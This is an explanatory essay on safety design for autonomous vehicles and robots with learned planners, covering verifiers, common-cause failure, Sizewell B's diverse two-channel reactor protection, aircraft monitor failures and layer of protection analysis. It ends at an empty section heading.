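# Defence in depth or a single safety system: designs for autonomous machines with learned planners

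## The design choice and the terms needed to discuss it

A self-driving car, a pilotless aircraft and a warehouse robot must all choose where to move next many times a second. In a growing number of these machines, a *learned planner* makes this choice. A learned planner is a component, usually a neural network, that selects the next path or action and learns its behaviour from training data instead of following rules written by an engineer. Designers use learned planners because they cannot write adequate rules for surroundings as open as city traffic, but nobody can verify such a planner the way engineers verify railway signal software.

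Designers therefore add a *verifier*, a separate and usually simpler component that checks the planner's proposal or the machine's state and can block or replace the action. Engineers also call it a monitor, checker or supervisor. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, recommended this split for self-driving cars. They thought the complex driving algorithms were unlikely to be certified soon, but that existing software safety methods could cover a car whose simpler safety functions were separate from those algorithms.

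Designers must still decide whether to base the whole claim that the machine is safe on the verifier or to make the verifier one layer among several, an arrangement known as defence in depth.

### One proposed action, from sensor to brake

When a car comes up behind a slow van, its planner might use data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to propose a trajectory for passing on the left. In *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*, Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević describe a design in which a verifier checks this trajectory but does no planning itself. The verifier processes sensor data with its own, simpler software to work out the free space in which the car can travel without hitting anything. If the trajectory lies entirely inside that space, the verifier forwards it to the actuators, which steer, brake and accelerate.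 Otherwise, the verifier withholds it.

A *fallback* is a simpler plan or controller that drives the car after the planner's output is rejected. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a reference architecture in which a selector can approve the planner's output, reject it, or switch to a fallback channel meant to minimise risk. After the car moves, the sensors take new readings and the loop starts again.

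The fallback is meant to bring the machine to a *safe state*, a condition in which it does no harm. For a warehouse robot that often means standing still. But a car stopped in a fast lane is not in a safe state, and an aircraft cannot stop in the air. A correct check is therefore not enough to make the machine safe. *Safe-ROS* (2025), which puts a formally verified safety system over an unverified robot controller for nuclear inspection, lists the definition of safe states and recovery procedures among the requirements for a full safety argument. The *trusted base* consists of the parts that must work for the claim to hold. Here they include the verifier's sensors, the free-space calculation, the check, the fallback and the brakes.

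### Why the planner resists ordinary verification

Engineers verify a program by comparing it with a specification, a statement of what it must do in every case. A learned planner has no full specification. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, argue that this undermines the basis of established verification, because there is no explicit design to check against stated requirements. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, add that the difficulty varies with the task. Engineers can at least set a maximum error rate for a network that detects objects in images, but for one that controls a machine, they may have to translate "drive safely" into a reward signal for training, which is much looser than a specification.

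Large networks are also harder to verify, because a tool has to search a space with many input dimensions to prove a property of one. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of learned driving systems, finds formal verification of such policies much less developed than benchmark testing. Better proof tools would help with size, but they would not supply the missing specification, which a proof needs as the statement to prove. Road testing alone cannot fill the gap either, because society demands accident rates so low that, as Terrosi and colleagues note, simple statistical demonstration on the road is infeasible.

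Safety practice is to change a critical system rarely and document every change, but developers of learned planners retrain them as new driving data arrives. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) retrained each of two learned driving planners on seven groups of logged scenes in turn, then ran the old and new versions through 56 simulated scenarios of 20 seconds. To pass, a planner had to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable surface, keep to the right direction and make some progress. One planner passed 32 scenarios before the update. After all its weights were retrained, it failed 19 of those 32 and passed only 4 that it had failed before. After the same kind of update, the stronger planner failed 14 of the 48 scenarios it had passed and gained 3. A lighter update, which left the stronger planner's own weights alone and trained only a small set of added ones, lost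 28 of the 48 passes and gained 2. Two refinements of that method each lost only one scenario that the old version had passed. One replayed stored examples from earlier groups, and the other steered each update away from what the added weights had already learned.

These are small panels, and the updates came from an archive instead of a working fleet. The pattern also occurs outside driving, though. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov (2020), in *TIGARS Topic Note 6*, retrained a network that sorts computer traffic into clean sessions and attacks. Its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it misclassified 784 of the 170,603 test items that it had previously classified correctly. They call these "regression faults". A network's average accuracy can improve while it loses particular abilities, and a safety engineer who relied on one of those abilities gets no warning.

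### Hazard analysis and functional safety

The terms for dividing up a safety claim come from industrial machinery. *Hazard analysis* identifies how a machine could cause harm and what must happen to prevent it. *Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. The International Electrotechnical Commission's guide to its general standard IEC 61508 (IEC, 2004) explains both with the example of a rotating blade under a hinged cover. Hazard analysis might show that lifting the cover by 5 mm must cut the motor and apply the brake, so that the blade stops within a second. That requirement is the safety function. A separate risk assessment then sets how reliably the function must work, given how badly the blade could injure someone and how often people lift the cover. Thick insulation that keeps a hot motor from causing a fire also protects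 people, but it is not functional safety because it doesn't respond to an input. The goal is tolerable risk, which IEC (2022) defines as the risk accepted in a given context based on society's current values. *Residual risk* is the rate of harm that remains with all measures in place.

Safety analysts also have to decide how much risk reduction they can attribute to each component. This amount is the component's *credit*, and the two designs differ in which components receive it.

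### Two designs, sometimes with the same parts

In a *sole-safety-system design*, the safety claim rests only on the verifier and the sensors, fallback and actuators it needs in order to act. The claim must hold even if the planner is terrible, so the planner's quality and test record do not count as evidence for it.

Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) give a demanding test for leaving a component out of the safety argument. The planner passes only if it could not compromise safety even by maliciously trying to do so in the worst possible way, with complete knowledge of the design. If it fails, it is relevant to safety, and its developers must build it to a correspondingly high standard. Claiming that the planner is unlikely to behave that way requires strong evidence, which the designer hoped to do without. A verifier that can withstand such a planner has a large practical advantage, because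 developers can retrain the planner as often as they like without revising the safety argument. But the verifier must then cover every serious hazard that the planner could create, including ones that are hard to express as free space, such as driving through a red light on an empty road.

In a *layered design*, the planner, the verifier and any further layers each get partial credit for safety. The planner seldom proposes anything hazardous, the verifier catches most of the hazardous proposals, and another layer (a speed limiter, an emergency brake, a person with a stop button) catches some of the rest. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for robots, with monitors across the whole control system and separate gates for decisions and for physical actions. No single layer has to be nearly perfect,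 but the designer needs evidence for every layer that gets credit, evidence that the layers do not all fail together, and new evidence about the planner after each retraining.

The same hardware can support either claim. IEC 61508 already allows for this in ordinary machinery. According to IEC's 2004 guide, a safety-related system may be separate from the equipment's control system, or the control system may itself carry out safety functions and so become safety-related. Whether a part is safety-related depends on its role in the safety argument. Two companies could build identical cars, with one claiming that the verifier alone keeps the car safe and the other claiming that the planner and verifier together do. They would need to give a regulator different evidence, and a dispute between them would concern the safety argument at least as much as the parts.

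Hardware limits what a company can plausibly claim about the independence of its safety system. In the *Safe-ROS* demonstration, the safety system and the robot's controller ran on the same computer and shared some software packages, although the architecture permits full separation. A company using the shared arrangement would need substantial justification for claiming that its safety system is independent.

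A single machine can also depend on its learned planner as the only safety system for some hazards but not for others. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) suggests calculating the share of critical hazards that have a barrier whose action does not rely on the learned policy, such as a mechanical limit or an independently enforced speed restriction. If 18 of 20 hazards have one, the share is 90%, and the safety argument for the other two still depends on the planner. The measure shows when a claim about the machine having a sole safety system is true for only some hazards. The paper cautions that it does not estimate residual risk. A barrier is also only as dependable as the sensing it relies on.

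### The accident rate

One relation links the planner to the verifier:

accident rate = rate of hazardous plans × (1 − coverage)

*Coverage* is the share of the planner's hazardous actions that the verifier turns into safe outcomes. If the verifier detects an obstacle and brakes but the car still hits it, that case counts against coverage. The term (1 − coverage) is the verifier's *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that a protective component fails when it is needed. The relation also applies when a person takes the verifier's place. *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* multiplies the rate at which a test car's automation fails by the rate at which its human supervisor fails to deal with the failure.

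Suppose that a planner makes one hazardous plan per 1,000 hours and the verifier misses 1 in 1,000 of them. The accident rate is then one per million hours. Testers can measure two rates of one in a thousand far more easily than one rate of one in a million. However, the product holds only for the planner on which they measured the verifier's coverage, because retraining can change the kinds of hazardous plan that reach the verifier.

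The example also quantifies credit. In a sole-safety-system design, the analyst may not use the figure of one hazardous plan per 1,000 hours, because it is the planner's contribution. If the analyst instead assumes one hazardous plan per hour, the verifier must miss no more than one in a million hazardous plans to reach the same accident rate. This assumption is still less demanding than the test of Koopman and colleagues, in which a malicious planner would pick the plans that the verifier misses.

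A *common-cause failure* occurs when one cause, such as bad weather, a shared sensor or a shared power supply, defeats several layers at once. Suppose 1% of the hazardous plans arise in fog that also makes the verifier miss all of them, while it performs as before on the rest. Over a billion hours of driving, the planner makes a million hazardous plans. The 10,000 made in fog all end in accidents, as do the 990 that the verifier misses among the other 990,000. The total is 10,990 accidents, compared with 1,000 in the first calculation. The rate is about 1.1 in 100,000 per hour, or about eleven times the earlier rate.

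Coverage has fallen only from 99.9% to 98.9%, which looks harmless on a test report. Making the verifier ten times better in clear weather reduces the total by only about 8%, from 10,990 to 10,099, and nearly all the remaining risk comes from fog.

The 1% figure is invented, but shared failure is well documented. Bloomfield and colleagues review experiments in which different people wrote programs for the same task. Pairing two of these programs typically cut the probability of failure by a factor of ten to a hundred, much less than if good programs failed independently. One explanation is that separate developers make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. For a vehicle, one partial remedy is to give the verifier different sensors from the planner's, as Terrosi and colleagues did in their simulated car, though heavy fog can degrade both cameras and lidar.

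### Missed and false interventions

A verifier makes a *missed intervention* when it fails to act but should have, and a *false intervention* when it acts but should not have. Salako and Muhammad illustrate both with an invented log. In one entry, a car travelling at 14.8 metres per second is 22.4 metres from an object and closing at 7.3 metres per second, and the verifier intervenes although the plan was safe. Two entries later, at 20.9 metres and the same closing speed, it allows a plan it should have stopped.

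False interventions can cause harm as well as annoyance. Mehmed and colleagues give the example of a car that brakes hard for no reason and is hit by the driver behind. The accident-rate relation leaves out such crashes. A fuller version adds a second term, the rate of false interventions multiplied by the chance that one causes an accident. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) accordingly scores a monitor on the hazard it removes, the hazard that remains, and the availability lost.

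False interventions are hard to count. Engineers can observe the outcome of a plan that the verifier lets through, but when the verifier brakes, the original plan never runs, and a safe stop does not prove that stopping was necessary. Salako and Muhammad therefore describe using the recorded data to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, and they concede that the answer depends on the model used for the reconstruction.

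Raw error counts can mislead too. Their worked example has 50,000 checks with only two missed hazards and two false interventions. Coverage, in the sense of detection, is 99.9% if 2,000 of those checks involved a hazardous plan, but 75% if only eight did. A verifier that made ten checks a second with the same rate of false interventions would intervene needlessly more than once an hour.

To reduce this problem, Mehmed and colleagues propose that the verifier send its free space to the planner, which then plans only inside the area that both have marked as free. A correctly working planner no longer proposes trajectories that the verifier would reject merely because the verifier's picture of the scene is coarser. The shared area cannot be larger than the planner's own free space, so a faulty message from the verifier should not lead a correctly working planner into danger, though it may make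 the ride less comfortable.

Designers who cannot remove the disagreement have to choose a threshold. A monitor that is too conservative makes the vehicle freeze or crawl, as *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* observes, and one that is too permissive filters out very little. If the safety argument gives the planner no credit, the verifier must be strict enough to meet the whole safety target by itself, and false interventions are likely to rise. Giving the planner credit allows a looser threshold, provided that the credit is still justified after the next retraining.

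## Sizewell B: combining a complex protection channel with a simple one

Sizewell B, a pressurised-water reactor on the east coast of England, has two separate emergency shutdown systems. One is so complex that nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults, so its assessors had to decide how much to rely on it. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, later worked out how to combine such a system with a much simpler one. Their work grew out of one author's involvement with Sizewell B in the early 1990s.

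The primary protection system runs about 100,000 lines of software. Besides shutting down ("tripping") the reactor, it tests its own hardware and manages its spare parts so that it stays available. It was required to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands, which are occasions when the plant needs to trip. The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less and does not depend on software. Either system can trip the reactor by itself, which engineers call a one-out-of-two arrangement.

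Each system also has four redundant channels and acts when two of them agree (Betts and Welbourne, 1992, *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications*). This redundancy helps when parts break, but not when all four channels contain the same design mistake. A second system of a different kind might help in that case. Below, "channel A" means the whole complex system and "channel B" means the whole simple one, as in Littlewood and Rushby's paper.

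The secondary system covered only some of the faults that the primary covered. The minister Michael Spicer told Parliament that the primary system would protect against all faults and the secondary against "the less unlikely" ones (Hansard, 1989). The plan therefore relied on the primary system's software for the rarest faults. This can be reasonable. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 years and the protection fails on 1 demand in 1,000, an unprotected fault of that kind occurs about once in 10 million years. A fault that occurs every year needs much better protection. The operator still had to justify the primary system. According to another ministerial answer, in Hansard's *Sizewell B*, the nuclear inspectorate would not let the primary system's software operate until the operator had made an acceptable safety case.

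### Why multiplying the two failure probabilities is wrong

If two channels each fail on 1 demand in 1,000, multiplying those rates gives the chance that both fail, 1 in a million, only if the failures are independent. As the previous section noted, separate developers tend to go wrong on the same hard parts of a problem. When channel A fails, the demand was probably a hard one, so channel B is more likely than usual to fail on it too.

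Eckhardt and Lee put this idea into mathematical form in 1985, and Littlewood and Miller extended it in 1989 to channels that different methods had produced. For each possible demand, let θA be the probability that a program from A's development process would fail on it, and θB the same for B. For a randomly selected demand,

P(both fail) = pfdA × pfdB + Cov(θA, θB)

Here pfdA and pfdB are the two channels' probabilities of failure on demand. The covariance, Cov, is positive if the demands that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B.

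Suppose that 1% of demands are hard, and that each channel fails on a tenth of the hard demands and on none of the others. Each channel then fails on 1 demand in 1,000. But both fail on 1% × 1/10 × 1/10 of demands, or 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times the product of their individual failure probabilities. Almost all of this joint probability comes from the covariance. If all of A's hard demands were easy for B, and all of B's were easy for A, the covariance would be negative and the two would never fail together. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, doubt that anyone could be certain of having achieved this for a particular pair.

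Littlewood and Povyakalo also describe engineers who multiplied the channels' failure probabilities despite possible dependence between them. The engineers were licensing a two-channel protection system that had to fail on no more than 1 demand in a million, and they claimed 1 in 10,000 for one channel and 1 in 100 for the other. They believed both figures were cautious enough to allow for some dependence between the channels. Littlewood and Povyakalo objected that this relies on caution about each channel to offset optimism about the pair, and that nobody had worked out whether the caution was sufficient. They calculated that, even with claims of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, an assessor with a 10% doubt that the channels were at least as good as independent would need to see 43,667 demands without a system failure. An assessor with a 1% doubt would need to see 1,055.

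### Experiments with separately written programs

Knight and Leveson ran the best-known test of independence, published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities separately write the same program from one specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared every output with that of a trusted reference program.

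Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed. About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is untrue when the computer's precision is limited. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, and the programmer with the most real-time experience shared several faults with others.

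The programs were short, at most 1,004 lines, and all solved the same problem. Some advocates of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. A later experiment supports the finding, however. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents and obtained 48 programs, in three programming languages, that passed the acceptance test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, when about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the failing programs made the same geometrical error of computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

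Redundancy still helped when Ron and colleagues let every possible trio of programs vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs, and 68% of the trios never failed. The worst trios failed 419 times, because two programs with the same mistake outvote a correct one. So diversity is worth having, but a designer cannot know in advance how much it will help a particular pair. Testing will not settle this at very low failure rates, where experiments cannot justify assuming that programs fail independently, according to Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*.

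### A channel that might be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby avoided the covariance by asking how likely it is that channel B can fail at all, rather than the usual question of how often it fails.

They call a channel *perfect* if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it operates. This differs from being correct, because a program can match a detailed specification that is itself wrong. A complex channel has no hope of perfection, but a very simple one that engineers have analysed thoroughly might be perfect. Since the claim could be mistaken, Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect" and give it a probability of imperfection, pB. Channel A keeps an ordinary probability of failure on demand, pA. Their bound then takes four steps:

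1. On any demand, A either succeeds or fails, and B is either perfect or imperfect. The system survives if A succeeds, because one working channel is enough, and it survives if B is perfect. It can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. An imperfect B would probably still handle many of the demands on which A fails, but nobody knows how many. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that it handles none. Then P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect).
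3. By the definition of conditional probability, the right-hand side equals P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect).
4. Imperfection is a fact about B as a whole and has nothing to do with the demand that has just arrived. Learning that B is imperfect therefore gives no information about whether A will fail on this demand, and the conditional probability is simply pA.

The result is

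P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB

*Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) explains step 4 with two urns. The first holds a ball for every demand the plant could make, black if A fails on that demand. The second holds a ball for every program that B's development process could have produced, black if the program is unsatisfactory. Each demand is a draw from the first urn and B's program was a draw from the second, so neither draw affects the other. With two ordinary channels, by contrast, a single draw from the urn of demands tests both channels, and a hard demand can make both fail.

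If A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000. Multiplying these two probabilities is valid, unlike multiplying two failure rates, but it relies on the pessimistic assumption in step 2.

### What the assessors do not know

The derivation treats pA and pB as known numbers, which they never are. Littlewood and Rushby distinguish *aleatory* uncertainty, which is chance in the world (whether a fair coin will land heads), from *epistemic* uncertainty, which is ignorance about the world (whether the coin is fair). The four steps deal with aleatory uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty can reintroduce dependence, because an assessor who sees A fail in testing may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the plant's requirements, which B must also meet.

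Littlewood and Rushby handle this by setting aside a probability C that some shared flaw defeats both channels, and they assume that the system is then certain to fail. With PA and PB as the assessor's estimates in the absence of such a flaw, the bound becomes

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

They suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, which is also the recommended limit on claims about common-cause faults in British civil nuclear assessment. The total is then about 2 in 100,000. Improving both channels to 1 in 10,000 cuts their product to 1 in 100 million, but the total stays just above 1 in 100,000 because C does not change. In *The reliability of the Sizewell `B´ reactor protection system*, Daly and Orme (1992) report that common-mode failure rates, not random failures, also limited the reliability claimed in the assessment of the plant's two systems.

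Littlewood and Povyakalo later found a different approach, which Littlewood and Rushby summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that pB is too, she can be 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than 1 demand in 100 million. She does not have to assume that her beliefs about the channels are independent, but 15% is a large doubt for a safety case.

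### Credit for both channels or for one

The bound of 1 in 100,000 applies to a layered design, where the analyst gives credit to both channels. In a sole-safety-system design, the analyst gives A no credit and must set pA to 1, as if A failed on every demand. The bound then rises to 1 in 100, which makes the claim a thousand times weaker for the same hardware. To restore the original bound through pB alone, assessors would have to believe that B had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby regard values of pB between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 as credible.

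That comparison underrates the sole-safety-system design, though, because it assumes that an imperfect B fails on every demand. The first test would expose a channel that bad. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the failure probability of highly assured software is its probability of imperfection times its probability of failure if it is imperfect. If the designer tests the simple channel, B, instead of the complex one, A, and the tests support a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 if B is imperfect, the claim is again 1 in 100,000, with no credit for A.

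After a learned planner is retrained, its failure rate needs measuring again, and so does any test-based figure for the verifier. The verifier's probability of imperfection would still hold, because a perfect verifier handles every hazardous plan, whichever planner proposes it.

Each number needs its own kind of evidence:

- **A's failure probability** can come from random testing, down to about 1 in 10,000. The tests must occur with the same probabilities as in real operation, and there must be a reliable way to tell whether each one passed. To be 99% confident of 1 in 1,000 from testing alone takes about 4,600 demands without a failure. By Littlewood and Povyakalo's account, that was about the scale of testing feasible for Sizewell B's primary software, while assessors of a later reactor design, the UK EPR, could consider 50,000 simulated cases.
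- **B's probability of imperfection** rests on a simple design, a formal specification that captures the critical properties, a machine-checked proof that the program meets it, and tests without failures. A single failure in the final assessment destroys the claim, and the developers must replace the channel. Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody had experience of assessing this number.
- **The common-cause term C** depends on a search for shared parts, such as sensors, and on scrutiny of the safety requirements that both channels have to meet.

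Tests alone cannot establish perfection because, as Zhao and colleagues observe, a long run without failures is consistent with both a perfect program and one that fails extremely rarely. In the worst case, even an infinite run would not raise an assessor's confidence in perfection. They therefore replace perfection with *quasi-perfection*, a failure probability below some tiny value ε. The bound becomes ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB, where pB is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect. With the earlier figures and ε set to one in a million, the bound rises only from 1 in 100,000 to about 1.1 in 100,000.

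British regulators have continued to ask for this kind of justification. For the UK EPR, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) required a demonstration that a non-computerised safety system was diverse from the computer-based ones, and support for the reliability figures claimed for the systems individually and in combination. Process-plant analysts use more standardised numerical credits for the same purpose.

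### False trips and monitored aircraft systems

In a one-out-of-two system, either channel can also trip the reactor when nothing is wrong, so adding B adds false trips. Littlewood and Rushby bound B's contribution to the false-trip rate by the probability that B is capable of false trips, multiplied by the rate at which it would produce them if it were. This risk is hard to keep small because a false trip can happen at any moment, whereas a missed trip matters only when a demand occurs, and demands are rare.

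A learned planner with a verifier resembles another arrangement in their paper, the *monitored architecture* that the authors consider for aircraft. An operational channel does all the work and a simple monitor raises an alarm if it violates a safety property. Some larger system must then make up for the lost function. The bound on the rate of undetected violations is

M1 + FA × PB1

where FA is the operational channel's rate of violations, PB1 is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting them, and M1 covers failures of shared mechanisms such as sensors. The product FA × PB1 is the accident-rate relation from the previous section, with the monitor's probability of imperfection in place of its measured miss rate. Aviation guidelines already give partial credit of this sort. A function that needs the highest level of assurance, Level A, can use an operational channel developed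 to the less demanding Level C if its monitor meets Level A.

False alarms depend on the monitor alone. If they are dangerous, Littlewood and Rushby would want the probability that the monitor is imperfect in this respect to be about one in a million, though testing the monitor can relax that target. They give the example of American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997. The aircraft had stalled and was rolling violently. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as physically implausible, and therefore as evidence of a data bus fault. It triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor had met its requirements, but the requirement for roll rates was wrong, because the aircraft really was rolling that fast.

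Designers can also do damage by suppressing false alarms. In 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. An independent device could detect the low level, but the warning computer ignored it unless both of the main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the likely reason was to avoid false warnings, since the main computers had better data. This made the monitor depend on the computers it was supposed to back up. They would have had the monitor check how fuel was distributed among the tanks. This property comes directly from the safety case, and checking it would have revealed the problem much earlier.

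### A verifier that has to interpret a street

Both incidents involved a monitor that inferred the state of the world from sensor data. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that this kind of inference can be reliable but not perfect, because its accuracy varies from one demand to the next. This is a serious obstacle for a verifier on a self-driving car. Comparing a planned path with a map of free space may be simple enough to prove correct, but the map is also inferred from sensor data, and rain, glare or a half-hidden pedestrian can make it wrong.

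If the verifier's perception is certain to be wrong sometimes, its probability of imperfection is 1 and the bound reduces to pA. The bound then gives no credit for the verifier, even though the verifier may prevent most accidents. To claim that credit, the designer has to use ordinary failure rates and the covariance. The covariance matters because a scene that causes an error in the planner may well cause one in the verifier.

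The reactor also has advantages that a car lacks. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* says the two-channel result assumes, among other things, a guaranteed safe state and a perfect way to tell whether channel A is healthy. A car in fast traffic has no guaranteed safe state, and its design can't assume a perfect check of the planner's health, because that check is what the verifier has to provide.

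Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, distinguish machines whose guard, their word for a verifier, needs learned perception from those whose guard can work without any machine learning. An unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace needs only conventional navigation to check its position and conventional guidance to turn it back. An autonomous bus on its own isolated track could have a similar guard. The argument from possible perfection still works for these machines. But a car on an ordinary street usually needs learned perception to recognise what is around it, and Bloomfield and Rushby know of no way to give that perception strong assurance.

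A designer can give the car a cruder guard that doesn't use machine learning, such as radar with emergency braking. But forward collisions are only one kind of accident, and Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which current emergency braking systems did nothing to prevent side-on collisions at intersections. The planner must also avoid triggering the brakes unnecessarily. Another approach is to narrow the verifier's perception task until engineers can verify it.

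### Diversity and defence in depth for vehicles

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend layering systems as a nuclear plant does. An ordinary control system runs the plant, a limitation system corrects deviations from normal operation, and an assured shutdown system acts if both are inadequate. In a car, a learned planner would drive, and a second system with different learned perception would check its actions. A conventionally engineered system, such as emergency braking, would back up both.

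Their safety claim depends on the backup. The middle system gets only modest credit, for keeping the backup's abrupt interventions rare enough to tolerate. This is close to a sole-safety-system design with extra layers to make it usable. But safety still depends on the learned layers for any hazard that the backup's emergency braking cannot deal with.

The middle system should not use the planner's model of the street, because both would then miss any pedestrian absent from it. Separate sensors and perception software help, but Bloomfield and Rushby warn that two models of the same scene will differ and cause false alarms. They prefer to combine diverse perception systems into one model, but concede that this supports only weak assurance. They also suggest several backup guards, each for a narrow situation such as slow traffic or a motorway, with an assured detector to choose between them.

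In the TIGARS project, a British and Japanese study of how to assure autonomous road vehicles, Bloomfield and colleagues used that kind of selection in a small radio-controlled car. One network decided whether the car was on a bend or a straight, and so which of two specialised networks steered it. This worked better than a single network, but the selector sometimes chose the wrong specialist.

They recommend that the organisations behind an autonomous vehicle write an explicit strategy for diversity, weighing its benefits against added complexity and new openings for attackers. Designers should use diversity to reduce their trust in any single learned component, and can vary the sensor manufacturers, training data, network designs and development tools. Separate teams should build and test each network. Above all, nobody should assume that the layers fail independently, and estimates of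 how far they fail together should come from experimental data where possible.

Retraining makes those estimates outdated. The project's test vehicle, a modified golf cart, measured distance with both a stereo camera and lidar. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a camera network might happen to compensate for some class of lidar failure, then lose that ability through a regression fault. The two channels would then fail together where they had not before. The project did not study how often this happens, but its observations do not rule it out.

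## Process plants: how hazard analysis counts protection layers

A chemical plant has too many protective devices for anyone to study each pair as closely as assessors studied Sizewell B's two channels. So process engineers use a quicker method, *layer of protection analysis* (LOPA), in which they give each safeguard a rounded failure probability and multiply the probabilities. In *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) think engineers have probably carried out several million such analyses. Bridges and Dowell helped originate the method and were the principal authors of its 2001 textbook.

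Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) began partly as a way to count several layers of protection towards a plant's safety. In the mid-1990s, some early company standards would have required an automatic safety system with a fixed minimum reliability wherever an accident could be severe enough, almost regardless of the plant's other safeguards. According to Bridges and colleagues, some of LOPA's originators needed it to defend plants that they thought were already adequately protected.

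### The calculation

VTT, a Finnish research centre, sets out the method in a report on autonomous machinery. It amounts to six steps:

1. Choose an accident, estimate how severe it would be, and find the rate that the company tolerates for accidents of that severity.
2. Describe one scenario, in which an initiating event leads to the accident unless something stops it.
3. Estimate how often the initiating event occurs.
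4. List the layers that could each stop the scenario, and give each a probability of failure on demand (PFD).
5. Multiply: accident frequency = initiating event frequency × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ
6. Compare the result with the tolerable rate. If it is too high, add a layer or make an existing one more reliable.

Suppose the pressure in a vessel rises dangerously once in ten years, and the company tolerates a rupture rate of 1 in 100,000 per year. If an automatic trip system is the only protection, its probability of failure on demand (PFD) must not exceed 0.00001 / 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 failure in 10,000 demands. Now suppose the analyst also credits a simple, independent mechanical relief valve that fails 1 time in 100. The valve reduces the rate of unrelieved pressure rises from 0.1 to 0.001 per year, so the trip system may fail on up to 1 demand in 100, a requirement 100 times less strict.

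LOPA's result is accurate only to about the nearest factor of ten. A team also has to identify the accident scenarios beforehand, usually by working through the plant's design and asking what could deviate from normal, and LOPA does not reveal any that the team missed.

### What a safeguard must do to count

A safeguard must pass four tests before it gets credit, which GE's *LOPA Workflow* attributes to the process-industry standard IEC 61511:

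- **Specificity:** it can detect and stop this particular accident.
- **Independence:** it still works after the initiating event and after the other layers have failed.
- **Dependability:** it achieves the claimed failure probability in service.
- **Auditability:** inspectors can check this from tests and records.

Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, points out that a safeguard can count as a protection layer in one scenario but not in another, and that mistakes about this are common.

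An analyst can easily give a relief valve too much credit. Several companies compared their records and found that the valves themselves had failure probabilities of 0.001 to 0.02. But many relief valves have block valves beside them, which workers close for maintenance, and a relief valve cannot relieve pressure while its block valve is closed. The chance that someone had left a block valve closed was about 0.01 to 0.04, even where a tag marked it as sealed open. As Bridges and colleagues report, an industry committee therefore set the failure probability of such an arrangement at 0.1 until the plant proves a low error rate or installs something better, such as a three-way valve that always leaves one path open. In the worked example, this change alone lowers the trip system's allowed failure rate from 1 in 100 demands to 1 in 1,000.

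Independence rules out some common shortcuts. One is counting the same shift of operators twice in one scenario. Another is counting a trip system with two sensors, one logic unit and two valves as two systems, when both halves depend on the same logic unit. Bridges and colleagues say that LOPA cannot be used if layers are not independent, and that the analyst then needs an event tree or a fault tree, which can represent a shared cause explicitly.

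Some consider it a major problem that analysts take failure probabilities from published lists without checking them against their own plant. The listed values can also conflict with the standards. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023), which applies layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to plants where people work alongside AI, gives 1 in 100 as a typical failure probability for a control loop. IEC 61511 does not let analysts assume a probability lower than 1 in 10 for an ordinary control system.

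### Safety integrity levels and the limits on control systems

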